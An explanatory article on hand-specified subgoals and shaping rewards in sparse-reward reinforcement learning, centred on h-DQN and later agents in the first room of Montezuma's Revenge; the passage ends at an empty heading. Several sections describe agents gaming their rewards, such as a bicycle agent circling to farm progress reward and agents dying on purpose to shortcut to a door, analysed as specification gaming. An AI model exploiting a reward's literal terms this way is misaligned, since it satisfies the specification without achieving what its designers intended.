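# Hand-specified subgoals in sparse-reward reinforcement learning

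## Sparse rewards, shaping and subgoals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that the designer's code computes after each action. In many tasks it is almost always zero and turns positive only after a rare event, such as finishing the task. Researchers call this a sparse reward, and agents with nothing else to learn from often learn nothing. One long-standing remedy is for a person to list subgoals, which are intermediate states or events on the way to the goal, and train the agent to reach them. In the first room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, subgoals include reaching the ladders, the key and the doors. A subgoal is hand-specified if a person chose it rather than the agent discovering it.

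### How an agent learns from reward

At each time step the agent observes a state, picks an action, and receives a reward and a new state. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. One attempt at the task, from start to finish, is an episode. The agent tries to maximise its expected return, the sum

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its size, and a reward 1,000 steps away for about 0.004%.

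A simple learning method, Q-learning, keeps a table Q(s, a) that estimates the return from taking action a in state s. After each step it adjusts one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the table starts at zero and the agent has never received a reward. Then every term inside the bracket is zero and the entry doesn't change. All actions still have the same value, so the agent keeps acting at random until it reaches the reward by chance.

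The time an agent needs to find a sparse reward by random exploration depends mostly on how far each mistake sets it back. For example, an agent might start at one end of a corridor 20 steps long, with a reward at the other end, and move forward or back with equal probability. If a wrong move sets it back one step, it needs 420 steps on average to reach the reward. If every wrong move sends it back to the start, it needs about 2.1 million. Montezuma's Revenge is closer to the second case, since the player loses a life by falling from a ledge. DQN, the DeepMind agent that learned many other Atari games from screen images, did about as well on it as a random player.

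A sparse reward is hard to learn from only when random behaviour almost never reaches it. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), described an agent that learned to balance a simulated bicycle from a single signal, a punishment when it fell over. An untrained agent soon falls, so it receives this signal often. The longest of one agent's first 151 rides covered seven metres. After about 500 falls, on average, the agents could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

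### Shaping rewards and the circling bicycle

Learning to ride a bicycle to a particular place is harder than learning to balance, because a beginner never gets there. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to do both. They used a shaping reward, an extra reward that a designer adds to guide learning. A shaping reward is dense when the agent receives it at nearly every step. Theirs rewarded the agent for progress toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so the agent learned to ride in circles.

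Suppose an agent earns one point for each metre it gains towards a goal 1,000 metres away. Riding straight there earns 1,000 points and ends the ride. Riding in a circle 50 metres across earns roughly 50 points per lap, because the agent gains points while approaching the goal and loses none while retreating. Ignoring discounting and any bonus for arrival, the circling agent matches the direct one after 20 laps, and it can continue indefinitely. Progress was a measurable proxy for what the designers wanted, and the agent could earn points for it without ever reaching the goal. Subtracting one point for each metre lost would bring each lap's total to zero, which is the intuition behind the potential-based shaping in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999).

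Designers have also used explicit rules to keep agents from exploiting shaping rewards. In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018), an agent moving through street panoramas received the full reward within 100 metres of its target and a partial reward between 200 and 100 metres, such as half at 150 metres. The designers gave these early rewards only once per location, and only while the agent was getting closer, so that it would not linger near the goal to collect more. A longer route could still earn slightly more than a short one, and the experimenters reported only the rewards from the goal itself.

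Engineers still use shaping. *CycleRL* (2026), which trains a bicycle controller in simulation for use on a real bicycle, sums five hand-designed reward terms, including a bonus for each time step the bicycle stays upright and terms for holding the commanded speed and heading. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) rewards its robot for riding forward, because with γ = 0.99 the discounted reward for finishing becomes small over long distances. The designers also checked that standing still in the finish zone earns more per step than riding can, a check the 1998 reward fails. Within an episode of fixed length, arriving early therefore always earns more than continuing to ride.

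### Options and two-level agents

A subgoal can be used in training as another shaping reward, or it can become a separate task with its own policy. The standard vocabulary for the second approach comes from *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999), which defines an option as a policy together with a termination condition and an initiation set. The termination condition gives the probability of stopping in each state, and the initiation set is the set of states in which the option is available. In the paper's example of opening a door, the policy is for reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it. The option is available in states where there is a door, and it terminates when the door is open. An agent can choose an option just as it chooses a single action, follow it until it terminates, and then choose again.

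A two-level agent has a meta-controller that picks subgoals and a controller that picks actions to reach them. The controller learns from a subgoal reward, also called intrinsic reward or pseudo-reward, while the meta-controller learns from the task reward. Hierarchical DQN (h-DQN), from 2016, is an example. A flat agent has one level and chooses actions directly.

Subgoals can greatly shorten the search for a sparse reward. Suppose the unforgiving corridor has a subgoal at every fifth step, and assume, generously, that the agent masters each stretch once it has reached the end by chance. The agent then needs about 1,200 steps to find the final reward, instead of 2.1 million without subgoals. This reduction comes from the positions of the subgoals, which in this example were chosen by someone who knew the corridor. A flat agent that received a reward at the same three positions would also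 benefit.

Sutton and colleagues showed that an agent can learn options for hand-specified subgoals in a small grid of rooms joined by hallways. For each of eight options, they set the value of stopping in the target hallway to +1 and the value of stopping in any other state outside the room to 0. The agent moved at random and received no task reward, yet its estimates for all the hallway subgoals approached their correct values. They stated that they took the subgoals as given and did not address where subgoals come from.

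A well-placed subgoal can still slow planning if the option trained to reach it ignores the task's other rewards. In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) used two rooms joined by a hallway, with a patch on the direct line from the start to the hallway where the agent lost one point per step. The hallway is the obvious subgoal because every route to the goal runs through it, but an option trained only to get there fast crosses the patch. Planning with that option was slower than planning with single actions alone, whereas an option that also counted the task's own rewards along the way went around the patch and sped planning up. The planner found the best route in every case, so the poorly specified subgoal slowed planning here but did not change the final behaviour.

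### What a person has to supply

Early researchers openly acknowledged how much of this work falls to a human. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, introduced MAXQ, which splits a task into a hierarchy of subtasks, and explicitly assumed that a programmer can identify useful subgoals. The programmer also designs the hierarchy and writes, for each subtask, a termination predicate (a test for when it is over) and a pseudo-reward for the states in which it may end. Dietterich warned that these are hard to get right because the programmer must in effect guess how valuable each end state is for the whole task. For example, if both exits from a two-door room earn the same pseudo-reward, the agent learns one way of leaving that it can reuse anywhere, but it doesn't account for which door is closer to the goal.

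In one maze task, a small error in a subgoal's termination rule would have taught the agent the wrong behavior. The subtask was to leave a hallway by entering the intersection at its far end. If the rule had accepted any intersection, the agent would have learned to step back into the one it had just left, because that was the easiest way to finish. Dietterich anticipated this and wrote a stricter rule. The error would have been the same kind as the one that made the bicycle ride in circles, but in a subgoal instead of a dense reward.

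Before any agent can use a hand-specified subgoal, then, someone has to settle up to six things:

- The set of candidates. Somebody decides that the key counts and the skull does not.
- A subgoal detector for each candidate, the program or rule that decides whether the agent has reached it. In a grid this is a comparison of coordinates. From camera images or screen pixels it can be a research problem of its own.
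- The size of the subgoal reward, both against the other subgoals and against the reward of the task.
- The stopping rule, which says when an attempt at a subgoal is over. It has to cover failure as well as success, and a common device is a time limit.
- Any prescribed order. Some designers leave the order for the agent to learn, and others fix it in advance.
- Any restriction on the environment or on payment that keeps the scheme working, such as the once-per-location rule in the city. Some tasks provide one for free, because their subgoals are one-way: the agent can reach each of them at most once in an episode, so it cannot collect the same reward again and again.

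This list applies to every case that follows, from h-DQN to the milestone rewards used to train language-model agents in 2026, though an entry may be empty. The hallway options, for instance, needed no prescribed order and only a minimal detector.

### Two questions for every case

What did the designer have to supply, and did the supplied subgoals mislead the agent in the ways dense shaping rewards do? Subgoals may mislead less, because the agent is rewarded when a specified event occurs rather than at every step, and so has fewer chances to collect reward without advancing the task. In a two-level agent, the meta-controller can also stop choosing a subgoal that never leads to task reward. But the backward step in Dietterich's maze is a reason not to assume that subgoals will mislead less.

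Supplying subgoals by hand makes it harder to compare agents. When a two-level agent with a list of subgoals beats a flat agent without one, the advantage may come from the list, the two levels, or both. In the maze, MAXQ's learning algorithm converged about ten times faster than flat Q-learning. But a person had also built facts about the task into the hierarchy, which Dietterich openly described as prior knowledge: the maze consists of intersections and hallways, and following a wall is a good way to get around an obstacle. A cleaner test of hierarchy would give the flat agent the same information, for example as extra reward at the same subgoals.

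Hand-specified subgoals weaken claims that an agent is general. For Randløv, the great practical advantage of learning from sparse feedback was that the trainer only has to specify which states are good and which to avoid, so the agent can learn tasks that no human knows how to solve. Her example was Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which handled one opening position differently from the experts and turned out to be right. Someone who lists subgoals must already know part of the solution, and has to write a new list for the next task. An agent that needs such a list may be very good at its game, but its score is weak evidence of how it would do in a game without one.

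Any subgoal on the list can also be specified wrongly. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. It counts auxiliary rewards and the choice of training environment as parts of the specification, and adds that a stronger learning algorithm can find a loophole that a weaker one would miss. A subgoal list that did no harm with one agent may therefore do harm with a stronger one.

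Specifying subgoals or shaping rewards by hand seems right for someone who needs one particular task done, provided the specification is sound. Many engineers would say that if a person can see that the key opens the door, making a machine rediscover it over millions of steps is a waste. Nor does someone who wants a bicycle to stay upright care whether the controller worked out for itself that falling is bad. Dietterich similarly defended the programmer's role as a practical tool for large real-world problems, and hoped later research would automate most of the work. This practical defense doesn't support claims about what an algorithm can learn unaided.

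Researchers have partly achieved the automation that Dietterich hoped for. *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning* (2025) presents an agent that selects its own goals and learns about as quickly as it would with external guidance. The agent treats all goals as equally important. Its average success rate improves and stabilizes, but its performance on any individual goal is unstable, which is a drawback for a user who cares about only one goal.

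## The 2016 agent that was given six objects to reach

*Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a paper by Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues for the 2016 NIPS machine-learning conference, presented h-DQN, an agent that combined a two-level scheme with deep neural networks. h-DQN took its goals from a list of six objects that its designers had drawn up. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, where DQN had scored nothing, it learned to collect the key and open a door.

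### The first room

Montezuma's Revenge is a 1984 platform game in which the player steers an explorer through a series of rooms, collecting treasure and avoiding traps. The first room has a locked door in each top corner, three ladders, a rope, a skull and a key. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) splits the route to the key into five parts: climbing down a ladder, getting down a rope, climbing down a second ladder, jumping over the skull, and climbing up a third ladder.

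The agent earns 100 points for the key and another 300 for opening a door with it. The steps along the way earn nothing, so the room is worth 400 points in total. Later experiments on the same screen, such as those in *Deep Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018), have the same maximum.

Random play almost never gets that far: Salimans and Chen found that random actions produce a reward about once in half a million steps.

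### One network for subgoals, one for actions

h-DQN has two neural networks, both of the kind used in DQN. Such a network replaces the table Q(s, a). It computes its estimates from the screen image, so it can also produce one for a screen that never came up in training. The controller's network estimates

Q₁(s, a; g) = E[r + γ max Q₁(s′, a′; g)]

where g is the current subgoal, E stands for the expected value, and the maximum is over the next action a′. The reward r is the designers' subgoal reward: 1 if the explorer has reached g, and 0 otherwise. The meta-controller's network estimates

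Q₂(s, g) = E[F + γ max Q₂(s′, g′)]

Here F is the total number of points the game awarded while the controller was pursuing g, s′ is the state when that pursuit ended, and the maximum is over the next subgoal g′.

The meta-controller trains on the true game score, and only the controller trains on the reward the designers made up. Suppose the explorer walks to a door without the key. If the door was the current subgoal, the controller receives a reward of 1, but the game awards no points, so the meta-controller receives 0 and its training does not favor that choice. This protects the agent against some bad subgoals, but not all.

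The two levels also discount differently. One reviewer for NIPS (2016) objected that the second equation should discount at every time step within a subgoal, not just once per subgoal. Kulkarni and colleagues kept the equation and explained that they discount over the sequence of subgoals.

Whether the discount applies once per subgoal or at every step makes a large difference to what the meta-controller learns. Suppose the explorer needs 200 steps to get the key and another 200 to open a door. With γ = 0.99 and one discount per subgoal, choosing the key and then the door is worth 100 + 0.99 × 300 = 397 points. With a discount at every step, it is worth about 19. Discounting per subgoal keeps distant rewards large, an advantage that comes from having two levels, regardless of which subgoals are on the list. The drawback is that the meta-controller doesn't account for how long a subgoal takes.

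### The training loop

Training repeats the following steps.

1. The meta-controller receives the screen and picks a subgoal g. With probability ε₂ the choice is random, and otherwise it is the subgoal with the highest Q₂.
2. The controller receives the screen and g, and picks an action. With probability ε₁ this choice is random, and otherwise it is the action with the highest Q₁.
3. A piece of code called the critic tests whether the explorer has reached g, and pays the controller 1 or 0. The program adds any points from the game to F.
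4. The program stores this step in the controller's memory and adjusts both networks, using random samples from their memories.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the explorer reaches g or the episode ends. The program then stores the whole attempt as a single entry in the meta-controller's memory. If the episode is still going, the meta-controller picks again.

The controller has a separate ε₁ for each subgoal, which is 0.1 if the controller reaches that subgoal in more than 90% of attempts and 1 otherwise. This seems sensible, since an agent that has mastered the middle ladder would mostly waste steps by wandering at random on the way there and should save its random exploration for whatever comes after.

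Taken literally, the rule could never take effect for the key while ε₁ is 1, because every action is then random, and random actions won't reach the key in 90% of attempts no matter how much the network has learned. Kulkarni and colleagues added that they lowered all the values to 0.1 over time, which presumably solved this problem for the harder subgoals. One NIPS reviewer liked the heuristic and hoped to see it properly defined and its effect measured. The published version of *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) made the definition more precise by including the 90% figure, which is not in the preprint, but it reported no comparison with and without the rule.

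Training had two phases. In the first, the meta-controller's exploration rate, ε₂, was set to 1, so it chose subgoals at random while the controller practised reaching them. In the second, both levels trained together and ε₂ fell.

Choosing subgoals at random is useful in the first phase because each attempt begins where the last one ended. Once the controller can reach the bottom-right ladder, some of its attempts at the key start there instead of at the top of the room. The subgoals divide the search as the markers do in the unforgiving corridor.

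### What people supplied

The six candidates were the top-left door, the top-right door, the middle ladder, the bottom-right ladder, the bottom-left ladder and the key. The list includes all three ladders from the five-part route to the key but leaves out the rope and the skull. None of the objects is a dead end, since the ladders are on the way to the key and the doors are where the agent can use it.

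To use these objects as subgoals, the designers had to locate each one on the screen. They noted that unsupervised object detection was still an open problem in computer vision and wrote that they had built a "custom pipeline to provide plausible object candidates", but they disclosed almost nothing else about it. A NIPS reviewer asked whether the subgoals came from the pixels or from the console's memory, and the published paper does not answer the question. *Enhancing Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning through Change Point Detection in Time Series* (2025) describes h-DQN's termination conditions as relying on "expert-provided goal pixels".

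Kulkarni (2016), in *Learning Structured Representations for Perception and Control*, a doctoral thesis that includes h-DQN, proposed replacing this pipeline by collecting frames from the game, finding candidate objects by how they move, and training a network to tell objects from random patches of background. The agent would then identify itself by testing which moving object responds to its actions. Only then could it list subgoals and start training as h-DQN does. In the 2016 experiment, people had settled all of this for the agent beforehand, including which figure on the screen was the explorer.

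The critic worked with statements of the form (entity, relation, entity), such as "explorer reaches door". The designers fixed the first entity and the relation, and the meta-controller chose the second entity from the list. The critic then compared the positions of the two entities and returned 1 or 0.

This test is loose, since an agent can pass it by standing at a locked door. People who write subgoals for the same room now tend to be stricter. In *Can Jev Be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a model picks the next milestone from a supplied list, and the description of the milestone for getting the key requires the key to appear in the on-screen inventory, so being near it isn't enough. h-DQN could use the looser test for doors because its meta-controller trained on the game's points, and reaching a locked door earns none.

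The controller also received object positions directly. Its input was the four most recent frames, each 84 × 84 pixels, plus an image of the same size that marked the current subgoal. So the controller didn't have to identify the key on the screen before learning to reach it.

The remaining design decisions were simple:

- **Size of the subgoal reward.** All six subgoals paid 1.
- **Stopping rule.** An attempt ended when the explorer reached the object or the episode ended. There was no time limit. One NIPS reviewer asked what would happen if the meta-controller chose the key after the explorer had already taken it, in which case the attempt might never succeed. Kulkarni and colleagues listed the ability to interrupt an ongoing option among the things h-DQN still lacked.
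- **Order.** The designers prescribed none, so the meta-controller had to discover that the key comes before the door.
- **Restrictions.** No rule stopped the meta-controller from choosing the same ladder again and again. Doing so earned it no points.

### About 400 points per episode

By the end of training, h-DQN earned about 400 points per episode, which means it usually took the key and opened a door. Kulkarni and colleagues compared this with 0 for DQN and an average of 4.16 for Gorila DQN, which spreads DQN's training over many machines and was the best of the earlier systems they cited. Asynchronous actor-critic methods, another family of flat agents, had got a non-zero score but needed hundreds of millions of frames.

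The published learning curve rises from near zero to about 400 over two million steps, but it covers only the second phase of training. The preprint gives the length of the first phase as about 2.3 million steps. The curve therefore omits more than half of the training, and a comparison of h-DQN's speed with another agent's should use the total of roughly 4.3 million steps.

The missing phase matters much less for the comparison with DQN. At the rate Salimans and Chen found, random play would reach the key eight or nine times in 4.3 million steps. That is very little to learn from, so the extra steps would probably not have changed DQN's score.

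The meta-controller's choices changed as training went on. At first it chose all six subgoals about equally often, because most of its choices were still random. The controller learned to reach the right door and the middle ladder first, and later the key and the bottom ladders. By the end, the meta-controller was choosing the key and the two bottom ladders more and more often. (One caption in the paper mentions a "bottom-left door". The room has no such door and the list has no such subgoal, so this is probably a slip for the bottom-left ladder.)

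One NIPS reviewer wondered why the agent didn't choose the ladders more often than the key, given that they lead to it. A sample game in the paper suggests that the meta-controller didn't need to choose every ladder on the way. In the first episode, it chose the key straight away, and the explorer died by running into the skull. In the next, it chose the bottom-right ladder, then the key, then the top-right door, and the controller reached all three. The controller could get from the bottom-right ladder to the key without stopping at the bottom-left ladder.

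Nothing in these results suggests that the six subgoals misled the agent the way the progress reward misled the bicycle. The controller could earn at most one point per attempt, because the attempt ended when the agent reached the object, and the meta-controller shifted towards subgoals that led to game points. But the experiment was a weak test of this, because every object on the list was useful at some stage. The designers didn't add a useless one, such as a platform that leads nowhere, to see whether the agent would learn to ignore it.

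The comparison with DQN also can't separate the effect of the two-level design from that of the supplied information. DQN wasn't given the list of objects, the detector or an image marking the target, and the paper includes no single-level agent that earned extra reward for reaching the same objects.

A flat agent can eventually clear this room without subgoals. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017), one with a form of memory reached 400 points after more than 300 training epochs, although the experimenters had to search unusually widely for settings that worked. The 2016 list therefore seems to have reduced the learning time to a few million steps rather than made learning possible.

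### A chain where every state was a candidate

The paper's other experiment, which needed much less input from its designers, has six states in a row, s₁ to s₆. The agent starts in s₂, and the episode ends when it reaches s₁. Moving left always works. Moving right works half the time and otherwise takes the agent one state left. The final reward is 1 if the agent visited s₆ on the way and 0.01 if it didn't.

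Every state was a candidate subgoal, so nobody picked out promising ones, and the detector only had to compare the current state with the chosen one. The two-level agent, which used tables instead of deep networks, received an average reward of 0.13 per episode over ten runs. Q-learning without subgoals learned only to walk directly to s₁ and received 0.01.

The 0.13 is well below what is possible, as a NIPS reviewer suspected. An agent that always tries to move right reaches s₆ before s₁ in one episode out of five, so it averages 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208. An average of 0.13 corresponds to reaching s₆ in only about 12% of episodes. Part of the gap comes from exploration, since the controller still took 10% of its actions at random at the end of training, but this alone would only lower the best average to about 0.17.

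A flat agent could carry out the policy of always moving right just as well, but it has no reason to try it, because fewer than one episode in a hundred reaches s₆ under purely random actions. The two-level agent occasionally picks s₆ as its subgoal and then receives a reward for reaching it.

This small experiment is arguably the more informative of the two on the question of designer knowledge, because the two-level agent beat the flat one with almost no help in choosing subgoals. Another reviewer dismissed the experiment as too trivial to be interesting.

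However, the approach is hard to apply to a video game. Treating every position in an 84 × 84 image as a candidate would give 7,056 subgoals instead of six, most of them in mid-air or inside a wall, and the controller would have to practise on all of them.

### How much was left for the agent to learn

Kulkarni and colleagues answered the charge that they had given the solution away by saying that the agent still had to learn which of the candidates were worth pursuing. This reply appears in the published paper but not in the April 2016 preprint. Between the two versions, a NIPS reviewer called the discussion of goals "purposefully opaque" and asked them to admit openly that a person could have defined the goals by hand. The reviewer thought this admission would not diminish the work, since the agent still learned how to use the goals.

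The reply is correct but covers only a small part of the problem. In the sample game, three choices were enough to clear the room. Six candidates allow 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 sequences of three choices, and at least two of them work: the bottom-right ladder, the key and then either door. If the controller could carry out each choice, a meta-controller choosing at random would succeed about once in 108 tries, counting only those two sequences. That search is easy compared with finding the key by random joystick movements.

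Most of the difficulty was in the controller's job. It learned, without being told how, to climb a ladder and time a jump over the skull from screen images and a reward of 1 or 0. This is a real result, but it is about learning to reach objects that people had chosen and marked.

The paper acknowledges the largest gap, which is that h-DQN would need to discover objects automatically to play the whole game. It would also need a flexible short-term memory and the ability to interrupt options. Without automatic discovery, someone has to extend the object list and the detector whenever a new room contains new kinds of objects.

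A different game also needs a new critic. Kulkarni and colleagues suggested that in Asteroids the agent could earn a reward when a bullet reaches an asteroid, or when the ship never reaches one, and that in Pac-Man it could earn one for reaching pellets. They offered these examples as evidence that the scheme is general. The format is general, but a person chose each goal after looking at the game and understanding what matters in it. One NIPS reviewer observed that the method leaves much of the work of building the hierarchy to the engineer, and wanted the paper to discuss the resulting limitations.

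The two-level agent in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) learned its own subgoals. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, two of them were roughly where the ladder and the key on the 2016 list were. Kulkarni returned to object discovery in *Unsupervised Learning of Object Keypoints for Perception and Control* (2019), where an agent learned to track points on moving objects without labels. By learning to move those points, it explored several rooms of Montezuma's Revenge without any reward from the game.

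Hand-written lists of subgoals for the first room are still used. *Mind-Studio* (2026) divides the room into eight milestones, each with its own Python test, and the agent has to complete them in a fixed order. The object positions now come from OC-Atari, an existing tool that extracts objects from Atari games, so Mind-Studio's designers did not have to build a detector. They still had to decide how close the agent must get to the foot of the ladder to count as reaching it, and they chose eight pixels.

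## The same room with other people's subgoals

In 2018, at least five groups reported agents for the first room of Montezuma's Revenge that built on h-DQN or competed with it. Some gave their agents more human knowledge than h-DQN received, others less. Because the room and its 400 points stayed the same, the results help show which parts of that knowledge the agents depended on.

### An expert who names the next subgoal

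Le, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, gave their agent more help than h-DQN had. They divided the room into four subgoals and fixed the order:

1. Go to the bottom of the right-hand ladder.
2. Take the key.
3. Go back to the bottom of the right-hand ladder.
4. Open the door.

The whole route takes more than 200 actions. The designers drew a small box around the landmark for each subgoal, and a program counted the subgoal as reached when at least 30% of the pixels in the box changed. This is much easier to build than h-DQN's object detector because the program doesn't need to recognise a key or an explorer. But it also doesn't identify what caused the change. The explorer might trigger it by standing in front of a locked door, and subgoals 1 and 3 are at the same place.

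The controller learned by a form of Q-learning, as in h-DQN, with a reward of 1 for completing a subgoal and −1 for losing a life. The meta-controller learned by imitation to predict which subgoal an expert would choose, rather than learning from the game's points. After each failed episode, the expert labelled the right next subgoal for every choice the meta-controller had made.

These labels also determined what the controller learned from. After a failed episode, the program kept the controller's experience only up to the meta-controller's first choice that differed from the expert's. If the meta-controller began by choosing the door, for example, the program discarded everything the explorer did on the way there. This makes the crude detectors safer, since a reward for reaching a locked door at the wrong time never enters the controller's memory.

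The right order of the subgoals never changes in this room, so a person could supply it once, along with the detectors, and a program could then label thousands of episodes. Le and colleagues pointed out that this person must understand the room but doesn't need to be able to play the game.

They made three further changes to keep the controller's learning stable:

- The controller stored no experience until it had earned its first subgoal reward.
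- Training on a subgoal stopped once the success rate passed 90%.
- Each subgoal had its own neural network, because a shared network lost its earlier skills as it learned new ones.

Of 100 runs, 89 learned the first two subgoals and 81 learned the first three. Only a little over half learned the fourth, and so the whole route, within the limit of 4 million frames. The runs had identical settings and differed only by chance, so a paper reporting only one could have shown either a clear success or a failure. In the ten best runs, the agent completed the room in under 2 million samples.

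Le and colleagues attributed the trouble with the fourth subgoal to its distance from the third. They added that a designer could always shorten the distance by inserting another subgoal. This is probably true, but it means the success rate partly measures how well the designer spaced the subgoals.

### Why h-DQN did worse in other hands

Le and colleagues also trained h-DQN for comparison, and it did far worse than in the original paper. It never mastered taking the key, even when they cut the list of subgoals to the first two.

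Le and colleagues blamed the memory the controller learns from, which fills with failed attempts when the meta-controller picks a subgoal at the wrong time. They concluded that in their setting h-DQN learned no more easily than a flat DQN. Finding the right order of subgoals can't have been the obstacle, because two choices between two subgoals allow only four sequences.

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *SDRL*, also compared their agent with h-DQN and got an intermediate result.

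| Who ran h-DQN | Subgoals | Separate practice phase | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* | Six objects | About 2.3 million steps | About 400 points after 2 million more steps |
| Le and colleagues | Two: ladder and key | None mentioned | Never mastered the key |
| Lyu and colleagues | Objects | None mentioned | Not reliably at 400 points around 2.5 million samples |

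The result in *SDRL* is compatible with the original result. The original agent trained for about 4.3 million steps in total, so a version that was still unreliable at 2.5 million may have needed more training.

The failure in Le and colleagues' experiment is harder to explain because they changed several things at once. The original controller trained on all six subgoals before the meta-controller started training. In Le and colleagues' version, the meta-controller trained alone until the explorer first reached a subgoal by chance. They added this rule to help h-DQN, which earned no reward without it. The original list also included the middle ladder, an easy target near the start, whereas their shorter list began at the bottom of the right-hand ladder.

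These experiments suggest that the original result depended not only on giving an agent subgoals, but also on details such as which subgoals were on the list and when the controller practised them. They don't show that the result was wrong.

### How much smaller is the search?

Subgoals seem to make the problem much smaller. Le and colleagues' meta-controller makes four choices among four subgoals, so it has 4⁴ = 256 possible sequences. A flat agent that makes 200 choices among eight actions has 8²⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁸⁰.

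This comparison overstates the gap, because many of those action sequences succeed. The explorer can pause on a platform, take a step back, or start a jump slightly earlier and still get the key. If the route to the key took 100 actions and only one sequence worked, a random player would need about 10⁹⁰ attempts. Yet Salimans and Chen found that random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

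The figure of 256 also leaves out most of the work, because the controller still has to learn the roughly 50 actions behind each of the four choices. By the same crude count, four separate searches of 50 actions cover about 6 × 10⁴⁵ sequences in total. This is the number to compare with 10¹⁸⁰, though it is still enormous. Nearly all of the reduction comes from splitting the route into four parts.

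Knowing the order of the subgoals saves much less in this room. A meta-controller acting at random would pick the expert's order about once in 256 episodes, so the labels probably helped mainly by keeping useless experience out of the controller's memory.

In a longer task, the right order of subgoals becomes hard to find. Le and colleagues also tested their agent in mazes of 16 rooms, where the meta-controller makes 10 to 12 choices with four or five options each time, so there are between about 1 million and 240 million possible sequences. h-DQN never earned a reward there. When they carried out the first half of the best route for it, its success rate levelled off at 30%. The agent with expert labels quickly overtook it without that head start.

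### Dying to reach the door

Le and colleagues allowed the explorer only one life per episode. In the ordinary game, an explorer who dies reappears where they entered the room and keeps the key. In the first room, that spot is close to the doors, so dying is the quickest way to get from the key to a door because it avoids the long climb back.

The penalty of −1 for losing a life would probably not have prevented this. A controller might learn from it not to die on purpose, but an untrained controller often dies by accident. Every accidental death after taking the key would put the explorer a short walk from the door, so the agent could finish the room without learning the way back.

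Whether the shortcut is a fault depends on what the designer wants. Roderick, Grimm and Tellex (2018), in *Deep Abstract Q-Networks*, called it "a valid policy" for leaving the room. The game deducts no points for a death, so the shortcut is fine for someone who only wants a high score in this room, though the lost life might matter later in a full game. But researchers mostly chose this game because it requires long sequences of actions before a reward, and the shortcut removes about half of the sequence. By Krakovna and colleagues' definition, it is specification gaming for a researcher who wants to test long-range planning, but not for one who only wants points.

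It seems reasonable, then, for an experimenter to block the shortcut, as long as they say so. Scores with and without the one-life rule aren't comparable, and the rule can even reverse the ranking of two agents. Roderick and colleagues compared their own agent with one that earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens:

| Agent | Rooms found with normal lives | Rooms found with one life |
|---|---|---|
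| Bonus for unfamiliar screens | 15 | 1 |
| Roderick and colleagues' agent | 6 | 6 |

The bonus agent relied on the shortcut because its measure of familiarity treated the explorer's position and the presence of the key as independent. The route back to the doors still counted as familiar when the explorer was carrying the key for the first time, so going back earned little bonus.

The comparison has weaknesses. The bonus agent's inventors reported the figure of 15 rooms, but Roderick and colleagues ran the one-life test on their own reimplementation, which found only seven to ten rooms with normal lives. They also ran their experiments only once. Still, a drop from at least seven rooms to one is large.

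This shortcut comes from the game's rule for restarting after a death, not from subgoal rewards. If anything, Le and colleagues' third subgoal steers the agent away from it by sending the explorer back to the ladder on foot. The original h-DQN doesn't seem to have needed the shortcut, since the explorer in its sample game took the key and reached the door in a single life.

### Thirteen subtasks, of which seven were useful

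*SDRL* supplied the most detailed description of the room. It used six hand-picked locations: the middle platform, the right door, the two lower ladders, the key, and a spot to the left of the skull. It also defined 13 subtasks, each with a starting location, an end location and, where it mattered, whether the explorer had the key. Lyu (2019), in *Knowledge-Based Sequential Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, stated that people had defined all 13 in advance. *SDRL* also used hand-written programs to find the explorer, the skull, the ladders and the platforms in the screen's pixels.

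They wrote the room's rules, such as which subtasks can follow which, in a formal language. A planner used these rules to propose a sequence of subtasks, and the controller practised each one. The planner then revised the sequence based on how well the controller did.

Over ten runs, the agent found a plan for collecting the key after about 500,000 samples and settled on the full 400 points after about 1.5 million. The final plan used seven subtasks. Four covered the way back from the key, which Le and colleagues had divided into two parts.

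The six unused subtasks help show whether bad subgoals mislead an agent. h-DQN's results couldn't show this because its list contained no useless object. One of the *SDRL* subtasks was to walk to the right door without the key, which achieves nothing. The controller learned to do it, but the planner left it out of the final plan. Bad subgoals took up some of the agent's practice time here but didn't affect its final behaviour.

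Part of this protection came from another hand-written rule, which penalized the planner 100 for any subtask that the controller completed in fewer than 90% of attempts. The rule removes hopeless subtasks, but it would also remove a difficult one that the task required.

The *SDRL* controller never learned to go from the lower-right ladder to the key in one stretch, or from that ladder to the right door with the key. These two subtasks are nearly the same as the second and fourth subgoals in Le and colleagues' experiment, where 89 runs learned the second and roughly half learned the fourth. The *SDRL* agent could do without these two subtasks only because its designers had also listed shorter ones covering the same routes.

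Lyu and colleagues argued that such descriptions are easy to write and adapt, because many tasks involve moving between places and using objects. They also assumed that object-recognition programs are generally available, but their own experiment needed custom recognition code for a single room.

### A grid instead of a list

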